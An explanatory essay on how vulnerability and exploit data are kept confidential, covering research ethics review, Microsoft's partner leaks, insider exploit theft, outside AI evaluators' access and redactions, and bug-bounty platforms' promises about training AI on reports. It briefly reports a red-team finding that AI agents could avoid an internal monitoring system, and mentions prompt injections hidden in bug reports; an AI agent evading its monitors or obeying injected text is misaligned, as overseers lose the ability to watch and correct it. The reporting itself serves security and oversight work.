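A study that attacks an AI model usually belongs in the second row of the table. The counts measure what authors wrote rather than how they behaved. A careful team may have left out its reasoning to save space, while a stock paragraph may have been pasted in by a careless one. The sample also contains only published papers, so the table omits any dangerous study that review stopped or persuaded someone to abandon.

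The team filled part of this gap by interviewing 24 security researchers for an average of 48 minutes each. Many were also reviewers or members of ethics committees. Several had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One avoided replicating sophisticated attacks on a university network, and another said many questions about the internet would be unethical to answer. So researchers' own standards prevent some work, although people who volunteer for such an interview probably care more about ethics than most researchers.

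The interviewees were less impressed by formal review. One described waiting about three months for a board's reply. Another had seen authors tell their board as little as possible to get an easy approval. Conference reviewers also depend on what authors choose to tell them. As one put it, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically." Reviewers can check only whether the paper addresses the ethical issues.

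Many interviewees also complained that conferences act too late. By the time a reviewer objects, the researchers have already run the experiment, and any harm to a live system is done. The interviewees disagreed about what to do with unethical papers. Some wanted to reject them outright to avoid setting a precedent. Others preferred to publish them as a lesson, and one pointed out that authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Many liked the idea of a standing ethics body that could advise researchers while they design a study, but they didn't know who would staff it or pay for it.

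### What carries over to AI security

USENIX Security applies much the same rules to academics who study jailbreaks as to those who study routers. Its guidelines mention tests of live services that give access to otherwise non-public models, and require authors to consider how such tests might harm the provider and its users. Authors who break a provider's terms of service should justify it in the paper. That won't protect them from a lawsuit, for which they would need a safe harbour, but it makes them explain their decision to people who understand the work.

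The disclosure rule fits jailbreaks less well, since many AI vendors don't accept reports about them. An author can show that they emailed the vendor, which should satisfy a reviewer even if the prompt still works when the paper is presented.

Many people who hold AI vulnerability data never submit to a conference. An independent researcher with no client or certificate to lose, and no ethics board to answer to, can post a jailbreak on social media the evening they find it. AI companies can publish on their own websites, as Anthropic does with its dashboard. An ethics board that took three months would give its opinion long after Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for severe flaws. When a model finds the flaw, any sanction has to fall on the people or company running it, because the model has no career to threaten.

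Losing a credential is a limited threat even in penetration testing, because a tester who loses a CREST certificate can keep working for clients who don't require one, whereas a doctor can't legally practise without a medical licence. AI red-teamers generally don't need a licence. A professional body could create a certificate for them, but it would have little force until AI companies or governments required it for access to their systems.

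Conference review also has very little influence over authors once their paper is published. By then they have what they wanted from the conference, and they may still have the exploit, the attack prompts and thousands of transcripts. The 2025 USENIX guidelines cover when to tell the vendor but have no rule on how long authors may keep this material or who may reuse it. A conference could ask authors to state their plans for the material as easily as it asks about disclosure, but it couldn't check years later whether they had followed those plans.

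The contracted evaluator is the closest match to a penetration tester. An AI company that hires an outside team can set the scope, authorise the attacks, receive the results and refuse to hire the team again. The contract could also include CREST's ban on reusing data from earlier assignments. An evaluator would probably want an exception for testing whether a jailbreak found for one client also works on a rival's model. The first client might dislike that reuse, even though the public might need it.

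## Non-disclosure agreements, leaks and theft by insiders

Unlike a code, a non-disclosure agreement names the company or person who receives the information, defines which information is confidential, and gives the other side a remedy if the recipient passes it on. The remedy may be damages, a court order against further disclosure, or the end of the relationship. The recipient also can't change the terms alone.

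Enforcing the agreement requires proof of who leaked, which is often missing. In a civil court, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not broke the contract. Suppose a company sends an exploit to 81 partners, and it later turns up on a criminal forum. Even if the company knows that exactly one partner leaked it, without other evidence the chance that any given partner did is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. Narrowing the suspects to two equally likely firms raises the chance to 50%, but the claimant needs more than 50%.

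Proof of a breach also comes too late to protect the secret. A court can order the leaker to stop and to pay damages, but it can't retrieve the copies, and the non-disclosure agreement doesn't bind the criminals who downloaded them.

### How Microsoft shares flaws early

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Security firms used to do the same analysis at the same time, so that their products could recognise the attacks. Microsoft started its Active Protections Program in 2008 to give these firms a head start.

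According to *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012), Microsoft sent members a technical write-up of each flaw, steps for spotting a malformed file or network message, and a description of the traces an attack would leave. It also sent a proof-of-concept file that triggered the flaw without doing further harm. Members used this file to test their detection rules, which they could not release before the patch.

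Microsoft relied on the non-disclosure agreement and limited what anyone could gain from a leak by sharing the data only as early as members needed it. Van Horenbeeck, who ran the programme, said Microsoft might remove a firm that failed to protect the data, and conceded that "risk can never be completely eliminated".

### The expulsion of Hangzhou DPTech

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from another device. Two days later the company learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020*, wrote that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had given its partners.

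SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in the published file. He had given the code to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and reports them to vendors. The Initiative denied leaking it. The file contained markers that Microsoft's security response centre used, so the leaked copy had passed through Microsoft.

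After an investigation, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network-security company, from the programme in May. Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that DPTech had breached its non-disclosure agreement, but did not explain how Microsoft had determined that DPTech, rather than another member, was responsible. Nobody has publicly explained why DPTech leaked the code.

This is the contract's clearest success, and it depended on a careless leak. Someone had published the original file, with its markers, where Auriemma, its author, could see it. If the leaker had instead written a new exploit from Microsoft's description and used it quietly, Auriemma could not have recognised it. The known sanction was also mild, since DPTech lost access to a free service.

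### A suspected leak in 2021

In a much larger case in 2021, Microsoft shared a critical flaw in its Exchange email software with the programme's top tier around 18 February and released patches on 2 March. Between those dates, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state carried out much of a campaign that compromised more than 60,000 email systems. Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report that TechCentral republished.

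The programme had 81 members at the time. Four told Bloomberg that they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, some without being asked. Logs can help clear an honest firm, but a dishonest one could leave out the relevant connection or pass the file on by other means. Microsoft was also considering watermarks, small differences planted in each member's copy to identify the source of a leak. It had used them before, but it is unclear whether the February data contained any.

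Microsoft did not publicly name a leaker. Expelling a member doesn't require the proof a court would require, because the programme's earlier terms gave Microsoft sole discretion over membership. But two people familiar with the review thought Microsoft was unlikely to remove any Chinese firm over the Exchange attack. Microsoft made about 2% of its sales in China, and members there gave it useful information about threats. A company that depends on its partners may not want to expel them.

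### SharePoint in 2025

The next suspected leak involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* (Babu) gives the dates of the notices, and *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) gives the dates of the patches.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher from the Vietnamese firm Viettel demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin and wins $100,000 |
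| 24 June | Microsoft notifies some programme members |
| 3 July | Second round of notices |
| 7 July | Third round of notices, and the first attacks that Microsoft later found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which attackers can bypass |
| 21 July | Microsoft completes the fixes |

The three notice dates, 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, match the programme's tiers for a patch released on 8 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said the first members hear two weeks before the patch, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Under the earlier terms, the middle tier heard five days before and the lowest tier 24 hours before. If a member did leak the flaw, it was more likely a firm in one of the upper tiers, because a firm that first heard on 7 July would have had only hours to pass on the details before the attacks began.

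The attackers eventually breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. (Paganini counts more than 400 servers rather than organisations.) Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

Childs thought the most likely explanation was that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits". The timing supports him, since the attacks began the day before the patch was released, too early for anyone to have worked backwards from it. But Childs isn't neutral, because his employer, the Zero Day Initiative, ran the Berlin contest and would also be a suspect if details had leaked before Microsoft shared them.

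The hackers could also have learned of the flaw in other ways. ProPublica found that Microsoft engineers based in China had been maintaining the version of SharePoint that was attacked, though it found no evidence that the engineers were involved. The contest had also made it public that SharePoint contained a serious flaw, which may have prompted others to look for it.

Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but its spokesman, David Cuddy, wouldn't discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). No public confirmation of a leak appears to have followed and, unlike in the DPTech case, Microsoft hasn't publicly accused any member over SharePoint.

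### From a promise to restricted supply

Without naming a culprit, Microsoft changed what it supplies. In July 2025 it stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government. China has had such a rule since 2021, with a 48-hour limit, so a Chinese member could face a legal duty to hand over what its contract told it to keep secret. Microsoft's current terms differ from the earlier ones in several ways:

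| | Earlier terms | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for the lowest tier | 24 hours before the patch | 6 hours before the patch |
| Members under a mandatory reporting law | No separate rule | Lowest tier only, with general information and no proof of concept |
| Duty to tell Microsoft about reporting obligations | No clause | Required for membership |
| Ability to protect data before release | No clause | Members must have demonstrated it |

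Cuddy had told Bloomberg that the affected firms would get a written description at the same time as the patch. The current terms provide it six hours before the patch, so either Microsoft relaxed the rule or Cuddy's account was imprecise.

Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, the new rule doesn't depend on Microsoft catching anyone or proving anything, because a firm can't leak a file it never received. But the rule applies to honest and dishonest firms alike. Customers of an honest Chinese security company may now get protection later than before, and attackers can use the delay.

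The restriction depends on a member's legal obligations rather than its conduct. A firm in a country without a reporting law can still receive proof-of-concept code, even if one of its employees is corrupt. Sharing only a written description also protects less than it used to, because language models make it easier to turn one into a working exploit, as Samba's maintainers have warned. Microsoft's six-hour limit may therefore come to matter more than withholding the code.

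### Peter Williams and the eight exploits

Employers have the same problem with their own staff. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US and allied governments. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Over about three years from 2022, he stole at least eight exploits or exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. Details from his plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero as the broker, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

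Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. Reports of the case give several sums of money, which measure different things.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $1.3 million | What Williams received in cryptocurrency, and the amount the judge ordered him to forfeit |
| Up to $4 million | What the broker agreed to pay, if every payment came through |
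| $35 million | The loss to L3Harris |

The middle figure is the least certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* quotes the US attorney as saying Williams sold the tools "for up to $4 million". Particle News' *Prosecutors Seek Nine Years for Australian Executive Who Sold U.S. Cyber Exploits*, a summary of the sentencing memo, reports that he received more than $1.26 million and was due up to $4 million more, which would make the maximum about $5.3 million. On either reading, he received much less than the broker had promised.

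The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports a forfeiture order, which takes away the proceeds of the crime. Restitution would compensate L3Harris for its loss, and the court scheduled a separate hearing on that for May 2026. Prosecutors had asked for the full $35 million in restitution. Few people could pay that much, so most of it would add nothing to the deterrent, though it might be fair to L3Harris.

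Suppose Williams valued everything he stood to lose, including his freedom, career and money, at $10 million (an invented figure). Under the deterrence condition, a gain of $1.3 million would not have been worth the risk if he thought the chance of punishment was above 13%. For a gain of $4 million, he would have had to think the chance was above 40%.

Williams had an unusual reason to think it was much lower. He led Trenchant's investigation into a suspected leak, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). He fired a researcher, reportedly for involvement in leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. The researcher said he worked on Apple's iOS, had no access to the Chrome exploits and was a scapegoat. The threat of a severe sentence does little to deter someone who expects to lead the investigation and choose the suspect.

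Repetition should have raised the risk, though. If each of eight thefts independently carried a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Williams may have judged each sale separately, or concluded from the first few that nobody was watching.

Uren expects governments to tighten personnel security rather than stop using private exploit developers, since they can't bring all of that work in-house. He is probably right, but Williams's background also weakens the case for relying on vetting, because he had worked for an intelligence agency and then for a defence contractor with strict security. A better control might have been to give the leak inquiry to someone who had no access to the exploits and didn't report to Williams.

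The US government froze the American assets of Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentence, after the exploits had been sold. The owner had apparently already founded a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around such measures, and the sanctions could not make a buyer delete the code.

### The HackerOne employee

A smaller theft in 2022 ended much faster. In an incident report that July, HackerOne said an employee had copied some of researchers' confidential reports and submitted the flaws to the affected companies under another identity, hoping to collect a second bounty. He had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers.

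On 22 June a customer complained to HackerOne about a message, sent outside its platform, that used threatening language to describe a flaw. HackerOne checked its access logs and found that only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been reused. It cut off his access within a day of the complaint and fired him the following week. Payment records and network traffic helped link him to a false account that had received bounties.

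The HackerOne employee's scheme required him to contact companies that already had the original reports and could compare his with them. Williams's buyer had no reason to tell L3Harris anything. HackerOne's logs were useful because a customer had given investigators a list of reports to check. If the employee had sold the same reports to a broker, the logs would have shown only that he had read them, which was part of his job.

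The same logs would help an AI company that holds thousands of unpatched findings, but only if someone other than the people holding the findings reviews the logs. The company would also need a way to detect misuse that no victim reports, and neither of these cases provides one.

### Confidentiality that hides problems

Non-disclosure agreements can also prevent disclosures that a code would favour. The people who described the suspected Exchange leak to Bloomberg asked for anonymity, some of them because of their agreements with Microsoft. Agreements meant to keep the flaws secret therefore made it harder for the public to learn whether the flaws had leaked.

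AI companies face a similar conflict when they give outside evaluators internal access. An evaluator may need to see unreleased models, internal security systems and records of failures. The company has good reasons to keep some of this secret, such as preventing attackers from using it, but it may also want to suppress a finding because it is embarrassing.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

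A right to redact can matter a great deal even without a right to veto publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion, and readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. The redactions were made because of competition between developers rather than a flaw that somebody might exploit.

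OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An evaluator can presumably refuse to delay, but it may hesitate if it wants OpenAI to renew the agreement.

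A delay makes sense for a flaw that OpenAI can fix, and a redaction could expire once the fix is in place. The AI Evaluator Forum has asked for similar time-limited redactions. Permanent redaction is easier to justify for a universal jailbreak that nobody can fully block, although the evaluator could still publish how often the jailbreak worked.

Evaluators can publish serious findings under such constraints. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, carried out by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that when testing began OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. METR published on 22 October, 93 days after the date to which the findings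 applied. By then OpenAI had closed at least this last gap, and it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also learn from the company's staff, who have their own confidentiality duties. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

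The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can have a good reason to speak to an evaluator and still send it something the company's policy forbids. OpenAI could also have applied a real rule more harshly because it disliked what the employee had said. Deciding between these explanations would require the messages, the policy and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people outside the safety teams. OpenAI's findings come from its own investigation, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct.

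Dismissal is a severe and fast sanction, but its effect on other employees depends on how clear the rule was. They can keep talking to METR if they know what is allowed, but if they can't tell which message got three colleagues fired, their safest choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect the company's secrets with less risk that staff withhold information they are allowed to share.

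## Promises about retention, reuse and AI training

A non-disclosure agreement forbids a company from sharing the data it receives, but the company may be able to profit from the data without showing it to anyone. A bug-bounty platform could train an AI model on its researchers' reports and charge customers to use it to find similar bugs, without the reports ever leaving its servers. At most, the researchers would notice that they had a new competitor.

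### The dispute over HackerOne's testing agents

In early 2026 researchers raised this worry about Agentic PTaaS, HackerOne's new penetration-testing service, in which AI agents do much of the work. The launch announcement, as IT Digest published it, described the agents as "continuously refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing real companies. Researchers who had sent HackerOne their exploits over those years asked whether the company had used those exploits to train the agents.

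HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that the company doesn't train generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, and doesn't let others do so. SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* summarises the exchange from a report in The Register. Singh and Prins (2026) then put the pledge in writing in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, which states that HackerOne does not "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve" such models on confidential customer or researcher data.

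The argument resumed a few months later over another product, Continuous Testing, which HackerOne had advertised as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's earlier findings. The co-founders withdrew the claim only after researchers objected, according to the tl;dr sec newsletter *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, which summarised a post by the bug-bounty researcher Joel Margolis.

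Neither episode is good evidence that HackerOne trained on private reports. Exaggerated marketing would explain the wording just as well. But the company has a motive to automate. *What Happened to HackerOne?*, by The CyberSec Guru, reports that it received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and that only about a quarter were valid. The newsletter's author thought it would be illogical for platforms not to build agents with the data they hold.

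HackerOne can get much of the benefit without training a model, though. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, an advertisement in the form of a customer story, says that validating a report takes 5 minutes with Claude, down from 20. If that saving applied to every submission in March, it would total about 11,700 hours. By breaking its pledge, HackerOne would gain only whatever training added to that saving.

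### Training, retrieval, stored context and evaluation

Suppose a researcher reports that a bank's password-reset page accepts expired links. An AI system could use that report in four ways:

- **Training** adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model becomes more likely to try expired links on every later target, and nobody can simply look up the report in the weights and delete it.
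- **Retrieval** leaves the weights alone. Software searches a database for relevant reports and adds them to the model's prompt.
- **Stored context** is a set of notes that the system saves from one job and loads for the next.
- **Evaluation** uses the old flaw as a test. The company tries several versions of its agent and sells the one that finds the flaw.

HackerOne says it does not train generative models on vulnerability reports, but that its AI assistant, Hai, does retrieve them to answer questions. According to the company's guide, *Hai Security & Trust*, the assistant retrieves only reports that the person asking already has permission to read.

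HackerOne's policy on stored context is less clear. According to its *Agentic PTaaS Reasoning and Context*, the company keeps a customer's instructions, source code and similar material only for the length of the test. But past findings also inform later tests of the same programme, so HackerOne must keep those. Both can be true if it deletes the inputs and keeps the findings.

The pledge not to "otherwise improve" a model should rule out evaluation on confidential reports as well, since using the results to choose the best version improves the product. HackerOne uses feedback from each test in product development and has a benchmarking system for its agents. It doesn't list what the benchmarks contain, so a researcher would have no way to know if their old bug had become a test case.

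### What counts as confidential

Sprague's answer covered researchers' submissions in general, whereas Singh and Prins limited the written pledge to confidential data. Under HackerOne's General Terms (2024), the content of submissions is confidential unless it is public, the recipient already had it, or it came legitimately from someone else. The written pledge therefore does not cover reports that researchers and customers agree to publish. This may not matter much, because anyone can train on a public report. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* makes the same point about blog posts, code and conference recordings that explain new attacks.

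The exception for "Non-Identifying Data" matters more. It lets HackerOne use aggregated and anonymised "statistical and other information" from submissions without restriction. A count of expired-link bugs at banks would clearly qualify. A general method for finding them, drawn from ten reports with the banks' names removed, might also qualify, and a competing tester would want that method rather than the count.

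The same General Terms let HackerOne use confidential information to improve its services and "to train AI models", provided no unauthorised outsider sees it. That clause was still in force in June 2026, after the company had published its pledge. The contract therefore permits what the blog post rules out, although HackerOne may not have used that right.

Customers have since received better terms than researchers. HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) require the company to get a customer's consent before it trains generative AI on the customer's input. It can still train other kinds of machine learning on that input, such as the models it has used for years to classify vulnerabilities. The researchers' terms of the same date give HackerOne a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use researchers' data for its business purposes, including product development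 (HackerOne, 2026). Those terms contain no promise about training and refer researchers to the company's online documentation. There, HackerOne promises to train language models on confidential customer data only "with customer permission", but doesn't mention asking the researcher who wrote the report.

HackerOne's pledge has already changed once. In 2023, Abma and Rice promised in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that private vulnerability information would never leave HackerOne's infrastructure or go to any third party. By 2026, the processing took place inside the infrastructure of approved partners, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. This was probably sensible, since few companies can run the best models on their own machines. But customers who had relied on the first version got a different promise without signing anything.

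### Bugcrowd and Intigriti

SC Media reported that two rival platforms, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, also had policies against training AI models on researchers' data, but the commitments in the platforms' own documents are slightly weaker.

Bugcrowd doesn't allow third parties to train AI models on customer or researcher data. It makes no such commitment about its own models, and it has used machine learning for years to select testers and sort reports. In May 2026, it began selling training environments for AI agents, each built from open-source software with known flaws. Bugcrowd told SiliconANGLE (2026) that these environments contain no customer data and no work by its researchers. This claim is easier to believe than a promise about a model's training data, because buyers get the source code and might recognise something private.

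Intigriti trains its own model to help sort incoming reports, using features such as title length, the number of headings, and who the researcher is. For text, it uses Claude through AWS and says this arrangement guarantees that no third party trains on the data.

Intigriti's contract limits reuse more than HackerOne's does. Under Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, the company may use submissions to operate and manage the platform in its normal way. Training a model to sort reports probably fits that purpose, but the company would struggle to argue that training an attack agent for sale does. The contract also has an exception much like HackerOne's, which lets Intigriti use anonymous or statistical information for any purpose, including commercial ones.

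### Controls on stored reports

Platforms support these promises with technical controls, which limit different things.

| Control | What it limits | What it doesn't limit | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal access | Which reports a person or agent can open | Misuse by those with access | Outside testers, partly |
| Logs | Unrecorded access | What someone does after opening a report | The platform and its auditors |
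| Stateless inference | Learning by the model from a request | Copies stored outside the model | The AI provider and its auditors |
| Zero retention | Copies kept by the AI provider | Copies kept by the platform | The AI provider and its auditors |
| Deletion | Later theft or reuse | Forgotten copies and models already trained | Nobody completely |

Stateless inference means the model treats every request as new. Processing a request doesn't change the model's weights, and the model can use earlier material only if someone sends it again. When Hai summarises a report, for instance, the model keeps nothing, but HackerOne stores the summary and a detailed log on its own platform. "Zero retention" likewise describes the AI provider's systems. It doesn't mean that no copy will remain anywhere, though researchers could easily read it that way.

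Outsiders can test access better than anything else in the table. HackerOne includes Hai in its own bug-bounty programme and invites researchers to look for ways to reach another customer's data. A researcher with accounts in two organisations could use one account to ask Hai for a report that belongs to the other organisation.

Access limits are especially important because bug reports come from strangers and may contain prompt injections. Bugcrowd assumes that a skilled attacker will always get past a model's safeguards. Its assistant can therefore only read data, has the same permissions as the person using it, and can't connect to outside systems. An attacker who took over the assistant could still mislead the user but would struggle to send reports elsewhere.

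After a customer complained, HackerOne used its logs to identify the employee who stole reports in 2022. Logs would be less useful for detecting AI training, because an engineer who copies a database for a legitimate purpose and one who copies it to train a model can leave the same log entry. An auditor could ask what the copy was for and follow it to the next system. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both hold SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, for which outside auditors examine a company's security controls. These certifications don't automatically cover a promise about training, so a customer would need to ask whether the auditor tested it.

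A promise to delete a vulnerability report is the hardest to confirm, because a company can show that a file is gone from one server but not that no other copy exists. If the company has already trained a model on the report, deleting the report doesn't remove what the model learned. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the report, which can be very expensive.

Intigriti requires researchers to delete any copied company data by the time they submit their report, and to cooperate if the company wants to inspect their compliance. But the licence Intigriti receives to the submission has no time limit. The platform reasonably needs old reports to recognise duplicates and settle disputes, but a licence lasting a fixed number of years could meet that need.

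### Pasting an embargoed flaw into a chatbot

Maintainers can also give away vulnerability data by accident. A maintainer who pastes details of an embargoed flaw into a commercial chatbot for help with the patch sends a copy to the company that runs the chatbot. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley asked on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, whether AI services might learn about an embargoed flaw from one user and make it easier for another to find.

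Greg Dahlman replied that training is too slow for that. The lists that coordinate Linux fixes allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model. He thought even a 90-day embargo was probably too short for training to be the main concern. He still refuses to put clients' data on shared services, because anyone who receives it might leak it. He was more worried about AI coding tools that read a user's files without permission.

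Dahlman's argument is convincing for a kernel bug that will be public in two weeks. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix, or for the thousands of flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that had no known patch in November. If such a flaw stays secret for a year, a provider has plenty of time to train on it.

The terms of each service therefore matter. In August 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer plans that it would train on their chats if they allowed it. It would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Business services usually exclude training by default, and some offer zero retention.

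A promise to delete data later is weaker than a promise not to store it, because a court can block the deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order remained in force until late September. It didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

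### Testing for training with canaries

A researcher who suspects a platform of training on reports could plant canaries, unique records that should appear nowhere else. The test works like this:

1. Write 20 pairs of harmless, distinctive sentences. Both sentences in a pair have the same form, such as an invented name for a test account followed by random characters.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. Put the chosen sentence in a genuine bug report and keep its twin secret.
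3. Publish a hash of the full list and the coin tosses, so that nobody can change them later.
4. When a new model appears, measure how probable it finds each sentence. Count a hit whenever it finds the submitted sentence more probable than the twin.

A model that has never seen the reports has no reason to prefer the submitted sentences. Because a coin chose them, each pair has a 50% chance of a hit. The chance of 16 or more hits in 20 pairs is

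P = (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 hits. A result this unlikely is strong evidence that the submitted sentences reached the training data. The evidence is weaker if the researcher tried ten models and reports only the best result, because there is about a 6% chance that at least one of ten models would score that high without having been trained on the sentences.

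This is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why the coin tosses matter in their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Most such tests have an unknown rate of false accusations, because nobody can retrain a large commercial model without the disputed record for comparison. The secret twin provides a fair one without retraining.

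Most researchers lack the access this test requires. Measuring how probable a sentence is requires the probability the model assigns to each token, and a company selling a finished testing agent has little reason to provide that. Researchers could type the first half of a canary and see whether the agent completes it, but that works only if the model has memorised the text almost perfectly. HackerOne could run the full test itself under an auditor's supervision without revealing the model's weights. This would cost much less than many of the audits it already pays for.

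Even with full access, a null result proves little. By the usual 5% standard, the test needs at least 15 hits out of 20.

| True chance of a hit per pair, if the model did train on the canaries | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |

At 60%, the researcher would need about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of success. Experiments suggest that even 60% may be optimistic for text that a large model was trained on only once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the methods barely beat guessing. The models were trained on a huge amount of text, most of it only about once, so a single document had little effect on them.

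Repeating a planted sequence makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on it, but many repetitions are needed. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't reliably detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. For long sequences repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a planted sequence above an unplanted one about 75% of the time. A researcher couldn't send a platform the same text 1,000 times without being noticed.

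Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models, with and without particular records, but their attack still scored below 70% on a similar measure in realistic settings. The method also takes more computing than an outsider could afford.

Canaries may be more likely to work against a bug-bounty platform, which would probably fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on a much smaller collection of reports. A model that sees the same few thousand reports several times is more likely to memorise them. But the company could strip out random characters or train only on summaries, which would remove the canaries and keep the exploit technique. The test also doesn't work on a classifier that outputs only a label such as "duplicate".

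A positive result shows that the text reached the model, but not how it got there. For example, the customer might have pasted the report into another company's chatbot. A careful researcher would put each canary in only one report and check that it hadn't become public.

### Attack datasets released to researchers

Researchers download many collections of attack data. A gated download requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the file. A research-only licence forbids other uses, such as building a commercial product.

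Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models, under strict terms in 2023. In some of the conversations, users try to get past a model's safeguards. Anyone who downloads the collection agrees not to pass it on and, if the publishers ask, to delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing. None of the AI companies' disclosure policies contains as firm a promise about deletion. But the publishers can't inspect a user's disk, and a person who gave a false name won't receive the request.

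Watermarks of the kind Microsoft has used would make leaks easier to trace. Suppose a dataset has ten places where either of two wordings would work. The publisher can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different copies and give each downloader a unique one. Two dishonest downloaders could compare their copies and change the places where they differ, so a publisher would want far more than ten such places.

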